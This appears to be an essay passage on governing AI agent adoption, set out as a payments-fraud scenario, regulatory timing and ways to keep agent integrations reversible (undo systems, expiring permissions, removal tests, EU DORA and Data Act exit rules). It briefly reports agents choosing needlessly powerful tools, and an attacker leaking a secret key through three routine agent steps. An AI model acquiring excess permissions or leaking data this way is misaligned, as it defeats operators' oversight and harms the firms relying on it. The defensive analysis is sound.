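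In the timing rule, a speed limit lengthens T, so agents can accumulate experience while a slow response still has time to work. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo don't calculate the limit for any real technology, or say who should set it or how to enforce it. Someone would also have to count integrations reliably, which is much harder than counting sales.

### The objection that the dilemma invites premature control

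Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues on the blog Technology Liberation Front that the Collingridge dilemma implies a solution, which is to control technologies early. He associates this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that people should restrict an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. He complains that scholars who favour early control rarely say in detail what they would do. He expects society to adapt to new technologies and "muddle through", as it has before. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on the same blog, warns that heavy-handed early restraints raise compliance costs and make it harder for new firms to enter a market.

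Some evidence supports Thierer. In 2023, many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits, say the letter seems premature in hindsight. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers.

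Societies have also managed to control some technologies late. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before making manufacturers clean them up. Regulation lagged but largely caught up. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. By the same reasoning, regulating late is sensible if agents occasionally pay an invoice twice, but not if they could cause a bank run.

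Early rules can also become entrenched. Suppose a regulator requires a clerk to approve every payment that an agent makes. Banks would build approval screens, auditors would check the signatures and software companies would sell products to manage them. If agents later became more reliable than clerks, all three would have a reason to defend the rule. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, list locking in poorly designed rules among the dangers of acting too early. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls premature regulation more damaging than continued study.

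These are good arguments against burdensome, permanent rules based on weak evidence, but they are much weaker against a light, temporary response. Scientists used such a response in the 1970s, when they paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Some experts feared that the modified organisms could spread catastrophically. After assessing the risk, the scientists resumed the work with stricter laboratory safety rules. Parson notes that this research was unusually easy to control, since public funders had influence over it and the researchers formed a small, close network. Thousands of firms adopting agents would be harder to pause, although a few large vendors could enforce a pause on most of them.

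A suitable first response for the payments agent might be a six-month freeze on new permissions to release payments. Firms that already had the permission would keep it, so nobody would face a sudden backlog. If a needless freeze cost 1 instead of 10 and the other costs stayed the same, the false-alarm threshold would fall from 10% to about 1%.

A quick, limited response such as a freeze can also give the regulator time to wait for evidence that would otherwise come too late. If the freeze takes effect one month after the trigger, adoption can grow for only that month, so the trigger can fire as late as about 36% adoption, rather than 7.7%. The freeze then covers the five months of confirming and deciding, and the regulator can extend it during unwinding if the harm proves real. By 36% adoption, agents in the example have accumulated about 2.6 million agent-months. The chance of having seen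 a loss that occurs once per million agent-months is then 92%, compared with 37% at 7.7% adoption.

In practice, the regulator should set the trigger well below 36% adoption. If the freeze took three months to start instead of one, adoption would reach 48%. Firms that saw the trigger approaching might also rush to integrate agents before the freeze. Existing users could become more dependent on agents even if no new ones joined, so the freeze would have to stop them from giving their agents more authority.

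The freeze would also do nothing about harm from agents that already have the permission. If the first case suggested that fraudsters could empty accounts, the regulator would need to suspend the permission at once and accept the backlog.

Temporary rules can become permanent through routine renewal, which would bring back the problem of entrenched regulation. Parson argues that governments imposing controls under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. Officials who fear blame for the next theft will have little reason to let the freeze end, so an automatic end date helps, particularly if the regulator has to publish new evidence to extend the freeze.

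## What makes a decision easy to correct

A temporary freeze is easier to undo than a permanent rule, because a regulator who turns out to be wrong can let the freeze lapse. Collingridge gave similar advice about technology in general. He said people should choose options they can easily correct later, rather than try to predict which option will turn out best.

Collingridge's advice comes from his view of knowledge, which Genus and Stirling trace to the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that scientists make progress by looking for errors in their theories, not by proving them true. Collingridge thought the same applied to decisions. Nobody can show in advance that adopting a technology is right, but people can keep checking its effects and change course when they find a mistake. He called this checking "monitoring", and Croy considers it perhaps the most important concept in Collingridge's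 work.

### Corrigibility and related ideas

Collingridge used several terms for what he wanted people to look for:

- **Corrigibility** is how easy a decision is to correct. It is high if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo the damage quickly at little expense.
- **Controllability** is how easily people can steer a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. It is high if they can respond to errors quickly and lose little performance in the meantime.
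- **Flexibility** is the range of options that remain open after a decision.
- **Insensitivity to error** means that a mistake, once people have found and fixed it, makes little difference to the final result.

In the payments example, the manufacturer could immediately withdraw the agent's permission to change bank details, but the decision to grant it was not very corrigible because the manufacturer took months to discover the fraud. A contract with a second supplier would have made the manufacturer more flexible but would not have helped it notice the fraud. If the agent had only handled refunds of a few dollars, the decision would have been fairly insensitive to error.

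Collingridge regarded corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent, although the example of the second supplier suggests that a decision can have one without another. Genus and Stirling read controllability more broadly, as how effectively, cheaply and promptly society can redirect a technology's development. The manufacturer might be able to correct all its own mistakes and still lack control in this broader sense, because it has no influence over how vendors build payment agents.

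Undoing the damage is often the hardest part. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency off switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) describes an older case involving an algorithm, not an agent, that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Two years after the authority stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

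### Testing agents for signs of inflexibility

Collingridge gave four warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Technologies like these can be cheap to run at scale but are slow and expensive to correct if building them was a mistake.

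Agents usually have short lead times. The manufacturer needed three weeks to set up a replacement for its payments agent. Preparation can take much longer, as it did for Tottenham Hotspur's support agent, but some of that work stays useful if the agent is later removed.

The size of the unit depends on who has to correct the mistake. A firm can add or remove agents one task at a time, which is much easier than removing part of a power station. But many firms' agents run on the same model, so a regulator correcting a fault in the model has to deal with all of them at once.

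Capital costs also fall unevenly. Most firms rent their agents and so have little money tied up in them, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep fixed costs low when nobody knows how expensive a mistake will be to correct. The suppliers have much more invested. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) cites a figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Companies with large investments have a strong reason to oppose restrictions on what they sell.

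Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider's special infrastructure may require an essential service to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. Replacing an agent that reads ordinary invoices and sends ordinary emails requires less of this work.

By these four signs, agents look fairly flexible to the firms that use them and much less flexible to a regulator. But the signs don't account for lost skills. Even if an agent is cheap, small and quick to install, a firm will find it hard to remove once it no longer employs anyone who can do the agent's work.

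### Croy's objection

Croy's objection that nobody can follow Collingridge's advice without some foresight runs roughly as follows:

1. Making a decision easy to correct usually costs money, as Collingridge accepted.
2. Nobody can spend everything on this, so people must decide how much to spend.
3. The right amount depends on how likely mistakes are, how severe they would be and how much it costs to look for them.
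4. According to Collingridge, people cannot predict these things early in a technology's life.
5. So his advice cannot tell them how much to spend at the time when they most need to know.

In 1908, nobody could have estimated the damage from cars' air pollution or the cost of monitoring it. Knowing that some mistakes will happen is not enough, because they may be rare or trivial. Croy adds that people sometimes have good reason to accept less flexibility in exchange for speed, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

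He has a similar complaint about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number of options is always practically infinite. People really want more *useful* options, but they need some ability to predict which ones will be useful.

Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing how it would interact with the world. This is plausible up to a point. A permission the manufacturer can withdraw on its own is clearly more flexible than one it has promised a customer in a contract. If the two cost the same, the manufacturer can choose the more flexible one without forecasting anything. But if the more flexible one costs more, Croy is right that the manufacturer needs some idea of how likely it is to use that flexibility.

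### How much to pay

Croy repairs the argument by dropping the claim that every technology should be easy to correct. Some correctable options are enough, and developers can use whatever they can predict to decide how much more to spend.

Rough predictions may be enough. Suppose switching off the payments agent without preparation would cost the manufacturer $300,000 in lost discounts, late deliveries and temporary staff. The firm could prepare by having its three former payments clerks process invoices by hand one day a month, or by keeping them on payments full time.

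| Choice | Cost per year | Loss if the firm has to switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | $0 | $300,000 |
| One day of practice a month | $6,000 | $150,000 |
| Three clerks kept on payments full time | $120,000 | About $0 |

Practice costs $6,000 a year and saves $150,000 if the firm has to switch off the agent, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that is above 4%. Keeping the clerks full time costs another $114,000 a year and saves another $150,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 76%. For a firm that puts the chance between 10% and 30%, practice is therefore worthwhile but keeping the clerks full time is not. Croy's objection applies in full to a firm that cannot say whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, because it cannot tell whether even practice is worthwhile.

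*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) likewise treats human skill as something a firm can pay to preserve, by keeping workers involved in tasks that AI already does better. This skill is also valuable to the workers in the labour market, so the firm may pay to maintain it and then lose it when they change jobs.

Croy's example of a correctable option was educational software that helps teachers make decisions rather than making decisions for them. The equivalent in the payments firm is an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve. Croy's main reason was that teachers adapt to new situations better than computers do. He acknowledged that this might change, and the reason is weaker now than it was in 1996.

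*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) finds that AI agents can erode the skills of the workers they assist, so gradually that people may not notice until it is too late to reverse the loss.

### Ignorance or partial knowledge

People can at least list many of the things that might go wrong with most workplace agents. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* lists 744 risks of operational failure and 485 of financial loss, mostly from agents that fully automate a task. Such a list does not give the risks' probabilities, but a firm can estimate some of them from a pilot or from its past experience of fraud and error.

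In the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson distinguishes new technologies from new ways of causing harm. Regulators have often coped well with new machines that emitted familiar pollutants. They had much more trouble when scientists discovered that a substance everyone thought harmless was doing damage, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. An agent that pays a fraudster is a new technology causing a familiar harm, while a run on a bank by thousands of interacting agents would be much less familiar.

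Parson also warns that some technologies, including artificial intelligence, are so loosely defined that people argue about the name instead of the particular risks. How much people know about "agents" is hard to answer for the same reason. Croy's repair can work for agents that process invoices, while Collingridge's pessimism about prediction is more justified for large numbers of interacting agents.

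### Parson's proposals and the case of nuclear power

For poorly understood risks, Parson proposes that official risk assessments make room for disciplined speculation, including about how people might want to use a new capability. He also argues that governments should be more willing to impose controls early, even on research, before they know exactly which controls they need. They should also give expert bodies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would raise problems of democratic legitimacy and of how companies could challenge decisions.

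Parson's account of nuclear power suggests that a technology can be safe without being easy to correct. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. Serious accidents are too rare for operators to learn much from them, so engineers built several layers of protection into the equipment, procedures and training. Parson puts the expected number of public deaths from radiation at zero for the Three Mile Island accident and close to zero for Fukushima, although the Fukushima evacuation itself caused about 50 deaths. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

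Parson cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems. The safety record also doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that nuclear power is slow and expensive to change.

This approach could work for only some agent risks. Parson attributes the success partly to the small number of plants, their technically competent operators and wide agreement that strict control was necessary. The few companies that develop the most advanced models are somewhat similar, at least in number and competence. Correctable decisions matter more for the thousands of firms that connect agents to their bank accounts, because those firms don't share these conditions.

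### Who can demand a correction

Collingridge would probably have disliked giving experts more authority, since he thought they were often too attached to the technologies they worked on. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted more influence for people who usually have no say in decisions about technology. He argued that to learn by trial and error, groups with different interests must share power, each with a veto. In the payments firm, a clerk might notice odd changes to bank details, but if only the manager who bought the agent can restrict it, the clerk can only complain.

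Vetoes can also prevent corrections. The purchasing department likes its two-day discounts and could use a veto to keep a faulty agent running. Genus and Stirling find that Collingridge did not explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence when others are more powerful. They also doubt that the small, gradual steps he favoured are enough for problems such as climate change, which need large, rapid changes.

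Tran uses two invented hospitals to distinguish the authority to correct a mistake from the practical ability to do so. In one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital cannot safely provide the service without it. In the other, changing systems would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that something is wrong. Tran considers a tested migration or a funded continuity plan better evidence that a hospital can change course than a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to leave.

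The law can also give people the authority to oversee AI systems without ensuring that they have the skill to do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

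### An off switch, but no staff

Suppose the manufacturer's last two payments clerks leave as well. The firm can still switch off its agent in minutes, which stops it from sending more money to fraudsters. But 4,000 invoices arrive every month, and nobody is left to pay them. If the firm takes three months to hire and train five clerks, 12,000 invoices will pile up. The five can process 4,200 a month, so they will clear only 200 old invoices a month and need five years to catch up, unless the firm pays for overtime or temporary staff. A manager might therefore reasonably keep the agent running despite a known fault.

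The decision to rely on the agent is therefore hard to correct, even though the firm can switch the agent off. The firm's results might not show this beforehand. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms that replace their staff may keep up their output while losing the ability to recover from failures.

An accounting firm in northern Europe had a similar problem even though most of its accountants had stayed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) describes how the firm, with nearly 1,000 employees, used a program for seven years to calculate how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value. The program was ordinary software, not an AI agent, and the accountants trusted it so much that they stopped checking its reports. In 2015 managers removed the program to simplify the firm's IT systems, without realising how much the accountants depended on it.

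The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but that person disliked the decision and left soon after. The others went back to doing much of the work in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures did not match. Nobody had been recording certain differences between the accounts and the tax reports. The program had always done this automatically, and some of the accountants had not known it was necessary.

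*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the accountants recovered. They studied the regulations, took courses, wrote manuals and worked out the program's methods from its old forms and records. For the hardest cases, they hired consultants from the company that had made the program.

This evidence comes from a single firm, where Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three employees who had used both the old system and its replacement. But removing the old system was easier in some ways than removing a faulty agent would be. The firm chose when to remove it, and the program followed fixed rules that its makers could explain. Staff could not copy an AI agent's judgement into a spreadsheet in the same way, and the agent's vendor might not understand the fault.

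The delay before the errors appeared also suggests that a short test may not reveal every problem. If the manufacturer worked without its agent for a day, it would learn whether people could still pay invoices, but it could easily miss a year-end task that only the agent had been doing.

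## Keeping agent integrations reversible

Reversibility can mean that people can undo one of an agent's actions, such as a payment. It can also mean that an organisation can stop using the agent and still get its work done, or that a whole sector can give up agents of that kind.

Reversibility at one level does not guarantee it at another. If the manufacturer could recall every payment its agent had made, it would still have only two clerks to pay next month's invoices. If it kept a list of temporary clerks, it could manage without its agent, but under a general ban a thousand other firms would be calling the same clerks. A firm that can remove its agent in an afternoon still does not get back the money the agent has already sent to fraudsters.

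### Undoing an agent's actions

Most methods of undoing an agent's actions come from databases. One is to stage changes, so that the agent works on a copy and software updates the real records only after a check. Another is to let the agent change the real records but log each step and the earlier values, so that software can undo the steps in reverse order. Where neither is possible, a compensating action may make up for the original one, as a refund does for a payment.

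Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) combine staging with a log in *Cordon*, a system that sits between an agent and its tools. It writes file changes to a hidden copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds emails and other outside actions in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole, because separate steps can each look harmless, and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent could leak a secret key through three routine steps: reading error logs that contain the key, summarising them and posting the summary to a chat channel.

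Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that each included a risky action. With no protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as checking each tool call separately, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test with five failed tasks, it restored the earlier state in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could always resume work. But they wrote the 45 tasks to include the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is little guide to what it would miss in ordinary use.

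The ability to undo actions can also make an agent better at its job. STRATUS is a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud software. According to *POLAR* (2026), it keeps a list of its actions, and a dedicated undo agent reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse. On two benchmarks, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, according to the review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). A likely reason is that STRATUS can try a repair that might fail, because it can undo it. However, STRATUS also divides the work among specialised agents, so the comparison does not show how much the undo ability contributed.

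Another system, SagaLLM, prepares compensating actions before a task starts and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A language model writes those actions, so they may be wrong too.

Even when an undo works correctly, it can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The restored file matched the original exactly, but the other person's work was lost every time. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. Mistakes therefore get harder to undo the longer they go unnoticed, because people build more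 work on top of them.

Few researchers have built undo into agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, were rarer still.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools from 20 servers into five classes. The examples below apply their classes to a payments firm.

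| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | 62% |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing a private note | 6% |
| Compensable | A further action at a known cost | Placing an order that the firm can cancel for a fixed fee | 3% |
| Hard to recover | A person or an outside process | Changing who can open the accounts | 7% |
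| Irreversible | No method works | Emailing confidential prices to a competitor | 21% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are labeled irreversible. These labels are drafts, and Sufi's own AI-assisted review of 148 of them matched only 75. It put 67 tools in a worse class and six in a better one, so the draft labels may well be too favorable.

Sent messages and disclosed data are the clearest irreversible cases. A firm can delete a public post, but it cannot make readers forget what they read. Payments are less clear, because an honest supplier will return money sent by mistake and a fraudster will not. Payments made with the same tool can therefore be reversible or irreversible depending on who receives the money, which the firm may not know at the time.

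Software could at least make the limits on undoing an action explicit. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service an agent calls should report whether it can undo the action and by what deadline. It notes that some cloud services might be able to undo an action but not the payment for it. If a bank reported a 4 pm deadline for cancelling transfers, a firm could let its agent work alone until the afternoon, then have a clerk check the day's transfers before the deadline.

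*Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve irreversible external actions. Such actions can be hard to recognise, since an agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attacker had got an agent to do something harmful. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused the harmful action in 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read any data, would have paused it in all 29.

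### Permissions that expire

Nobody has to undo an action that an agent was unable to take. Under the security principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Firms cannot rely on agents to apply this principle to themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

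*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent starts with only an identity, instead of receiving all its permissions at the start. When the agent needs to do something, software checks the user, the policy and the particular request before granting the authority. If each grant also expires after use, a firm can disable the agent by refusing its next request, without searching several systems for passwords the agent still holds.

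Predicting which permissions a task needs is the hard part. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested ways to limit agents' permissions, using office tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 28% of the exposure, a measure that gives dangerous permissions more weight. Adding a small AI model that read each task and predicted the permissions it required removed 84%.

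But that figure includes permissions the model wrongly removed, and 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% would be too high for a company to enforce. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced this to 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. Anyone who can alter a task's description may also be able to trick the model into granting too much.

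Even a rough version of this would have helped the manufacturer. Its agent always had permission to change bank details, although suppliers seldom change banks.

### Making an agent removable

An organisation that can undo an agent's actions and revoke its permissions may still be unable to work without it. To avoid this, the organisation has to keep a way to do the work that does not depend on the agent.

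To keep the integration reversible, the manufacturer could start by storing its agent's instructions as ordinary text, and its supplier records and payment log in its own database instead of the vendor's product. It should also keep a description of the work that is written for people, because the agent's instructions may not mention whom to call about a disputed invoice or why the firm always pays a certain supplier early.

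Open standards make connections portable too. If the firm connects its accounting software through the Model Context Protocol, a rival's agent that supports the standard should be able to use the same connection. The new agent may still behave differently from the old one, so the firm also needs a set of past invoices, some of them fraudulent, with known correct answers to test any replacement.

A second supplier is useful if the firm has already tested that supplier's agent on its own work and the two suppliers do not rent the same underlying model. After removing Claude, the Pentagon made having several models its main aim. A firm could also keep a model whose weights it has downloaded, which no supplier can withdraw, though regulators could not easily withdraw it either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that such models spread irreversibly, so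 a firm that protects itself this way can make the sector harder to control.

Part of the fallback could be an ordinary program that pays any invoice that exactly matches an order and comes from a supplier whose details have not changed. If half the manufacturer's invoices met those conditions, its two clerks could pay most of the others, and the firm would cover about 92% of the work without its agent. In practice the figure would be somewhat lower, because the clerks would get all the difficult invoices.

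### A removal test

An organisation can find out whether it could do without an agent by switching the agent off for a week and measuring three things:

- **Time to disable** runs from the decision until the agent's last action. It includes payments already in the queue, scheduled jobs and any other agents that use the same login.
- **Time to restore service** runs until the organisation can again keep up with new work, at a standard it wrote down beforehand.
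- **Fallback coverage** is the share of normal work that people or simpler software complete correctly in the meantime.

The original manufacturer would do well on the first measure and badly on the others, with fallback coverage of only 42%.

The organisation should run the test twice, once with a rival's agent in place of the current one and once with no agent. If it passes only the first, it has reduced its dependence on the vendor but not on agents.

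A count of completed invoices will not reveal every fault. Clerks who are out of practice may miss suspicious invoices, so the firm could add 20 fake ones to the test and count how many the clerks catch. At least one test should also cover the end of the financial year, to show any yearly tasks that only the agent has been doing.

Some organisations may find a week without the agent too disruptive, and could instead have people do a tenth of the work for a whole quarter. At the manufacturer that would be 400 invoices a month, which would take about half of one clerk's time. This would probably reveal more about month-end tasks than a week would, but less about whether the firm could cope with the full load.

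### Exit plans for financial firms

Even if every firm tested its own plans for giving up agents, a sector might still be unable to do so, because the plans could all depend on the same suppliers. EU law already addresses part of this problem in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, payment institutions, insurers, trading venues and most other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support a "critical or important function". Roughly, that is a function whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or ability to comply with the law.

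A firm must be able to leave such a supplier without disrupting its business or reducing the quality of service to its clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves.

DORA's rules on suppliers cover digital and data services provided through computer systems on an ongoing basis. They do not mention AI, but an agent that a bank rents from a vendor very probably counts as such a service. If so, the exit duties apply when the agent supports a critical or important function. They probably do not apply to an agent that a bank builds and runs itself on a downloaded model, since no outside company provides the service. DORA applies to the manufacturer's bank but not to the manufacturer.

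For agents, the main weakness is that the exit plan may be to move to another supplier. DORA requires firms to identify ways of transferring the service "to alternative providers" or bringing it in-house, and a bank could do either with a different agent. These provisions do not clearly require a plan for doing the work without agents. Five hundred banks could each have a sound plan to switch to one of the same three rivals, but every plan would fail if a regulator found the same fault in all three. The transition period also depends on the old service being safe to keep using, which it would not be if the bank were leaving because the agent was sending money to criminals.

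Exit rights can also be hard to use in practice. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* reports the view of Copla, a vendor, that a bank can be free to terminate a service and still find it "operationally immovable". Copla has a commercial interest in this claim, but the manufacturer was in exactly that position.

DORA could also help regulators measure exposure before any harm occurs. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and tell their regulators at least once a year what kinds of services they have newly bought and for which functions. If the register identified agents and their permissions, regulators could count them. Annual reports alone would be too slow, though. Stein's count of payment servers doubled about every two and a half months, or nearly five times between annual reports.

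### Switching rights under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025, according to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*. Under the Act's text on EUR-Lex, a supplier may require up to two months' notice and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days while keeping the service running. If it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months. A switch can therefore lawfully take about three months, or up to nine with the longer deadline, and the customer may extend the transition once. A customer that considers its agent dangerous can stop using it at once, but may have to keep paying for it.

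Whether the Act covers agents is less certain. It applies to "data processing services", which *EU Data Act*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains as online access to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources, including software sold as a service. Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime* adds that whether a service qualifies depends on its functions and has to be decided case by case. An agent that a vendor runs on its own servers and sells to many customers probably qualifies. The ban on switching charges and some of the technical duties do not apply if the vendor built most of the agent's main features for a single customer and does not sell it widely.

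The customer can take its data and "digital assets", which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes as essentially the content the customer uploaded. For the manufacturer, that should include its written instructions and supplier records. It might not include everything the agent has stored about the manufacturer while working, because the agent's supplier may withhold data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets.

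The Act also does not guarantee that the new agent will work as well as the old one. Suppliers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers get equivalent results from their new service. Software suppliers mostly have to provide open interfaces and export the data in a format that other programs can read.

From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for the switching process. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that customers can still face their own migration costs. With agents, these are likely to be most of the expense. The rules may change. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on a package of digital laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package would amend the Data Act, but that the European Parliament is not expected to adopt its position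 until February 2027.

The Data Act treats dependence as a problem between a customer and its supplier. It makes switching from one agent to another easier, but it does not help a sector that needs to stop using agents.

### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a permission, contract or rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The manufacturer became dependent on its agent without deciding to, and with an expiry clause someone would have had to decide. Its contract with the vendor could end every year, with renewal conditional on the latest removal test. A regulator could likewise permit firms to let agents release payments, with the permission expiring after 12 months unless renewed.

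Contracts with suppliers and customers need a slightly different clause. The purchasing department agreed to pay within two days in return for a discount. If the agreement had let the firm go back to paying full price within 30 days whenever it suspended its agent, the firm would have lost some discounts but kept its promises.

An expiry date has little effect on a firm that cannot work without its agent, because the firm will renew the contract whatever the test shows. The clause therefore depends on the firm having a fallback. If safety rules have expiry dates, a useful rule may lapse because nobody got round to renewing it.

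### What reversibility costs

Duplicate staffing is the most obvious cost. Keeping the three clerks on payments full time would cancel much of what the manufacturer saves by using the agent, and even practice days take people away from other work.

Approvals slow the work. In the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, the agent had successfully completed 770 harmless tasks. Under their stricter rule, it would have had to stop and ask for approval at least once in 85% of them. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them. Chen and colleagues report that tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon, but they exclude time spent waiting for approval. Some tasks may also have been shorter only because Cordon blocked them.

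Reversible agents may also perform worse. A fifth of Noyan's tasks lacked a permission they needed. A firm that wants to be able to switch suppliers may have to avoid features that only one supplier offers, which may be the best ones.

Common standards have a less visible drawback. By making it easier to change supplier, they make agents safer to adopt, so more firms adopt them and more software companies design their products for agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to make it easier to switch between online services as well, since one agent can work across many of them. A firm that relied on this could leave any single service more easily, but only while it had an agent. This is no reason to oppose standards, since they reduce vendor entrenchment. But a regulator should not assume that a sector could cope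 with a restriction on all agents just because its firms can switch suppliers or services easily.

### A reversible payments agent

The manufacturer could have used its agent for most of the same work and kept a way back. In the reversible version:

- The agent matches invoices and drafts payments, which wait in an outbox until 4 pm. A clerk looks through the large or unusual ones before the bank receives them. Suppliers still get their money within two days.
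- The agent cannot change bank details. A clerk telephones the supplier on a number already on file, which takes about three hours a week.
- The agent's permission to release small payments expires every month, and a manager has to renew it.
- Instructions, supplier records and the payment log stay in the firm's own systems.
- The discount agreements allow the firm to revert to 30 days.
- The three former payments clerks process invoices by hand one day a month, and return to payments for a week each year for the removal test.
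- The firm keeps a contract with a second supplier and tests its agent on past invoices.

Clerks who practise only once a month will be slower, so suppose they need 12 minutes per invoice instead of 10. The three of them and the two regular clerks can then process 3,780 invoices a month.

| Measure | Original firm | Reversible version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to disable | Minutes | Minutes |
| Fallback coverage | 42% | 95% |
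| Time to restore service | Three months | Two days, with some overtime |

The two days allow time to recall the three clerks from their other jobs. Each clerk would work about eight hours' overtime a month to cover the remaining 5% of invoices. Because the firm uses its own staff, the plan would also work under a general ban, when temporary clerks would be hard to find. Other departments would be three people short for as long as the ban lasted.

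The ban on changing bank details would have stopped the fraud in the original example. The firm could have thought of it beforehand without foreseeing any problem peculiar to agents, because accountants have confirmed new bank details by telephone for years. The other measures work even if the firm has not guessed the fault in advance. If the agent misjudged which invoices were genuine, the firm could cancel whatever was in the outbox, switch the agent off and return the work to its clerks.

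If unwinding took days across the whole sector, regulators could also wait for more evidence before acting, as the timing rule showed.

### Who would pay

At the clerks' wages in the earlier example, the practice days cost $6,000 a year, the telephone checks about $4,000 and the annual test $2,500. If the second supplier costs another $5,000, the total is about $17,500. Suppose switching off the agent would cost the firm $300,000 without these measures and $60,000 with them, and the firm has a 5% chance each year of having to do it. Leaving aside any thefts they prevent, the measures would save an average of $12,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so the firm would be better off without them.

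But the firm's suppliers also lose money when it stops paying them. If the measures would save the suppliers $160,000 in the same event, they are worth another $8,000 a year on average. That brings the total benefit to $20,000 a year, which is more than the cost, but the firm has no reason to count the suppliers' share.

Firms have even less incentive to keep integrations reversible when the benefit is a regulator's ability to act. One firm's preparations barely reduce the disruption from a sector-wide restriction, so each firm would rather leave the expense to others. Firms might even gain by being unprepared, because a regulator will hesitate to restrict agents if that would leave thousands of invoices unpaid.

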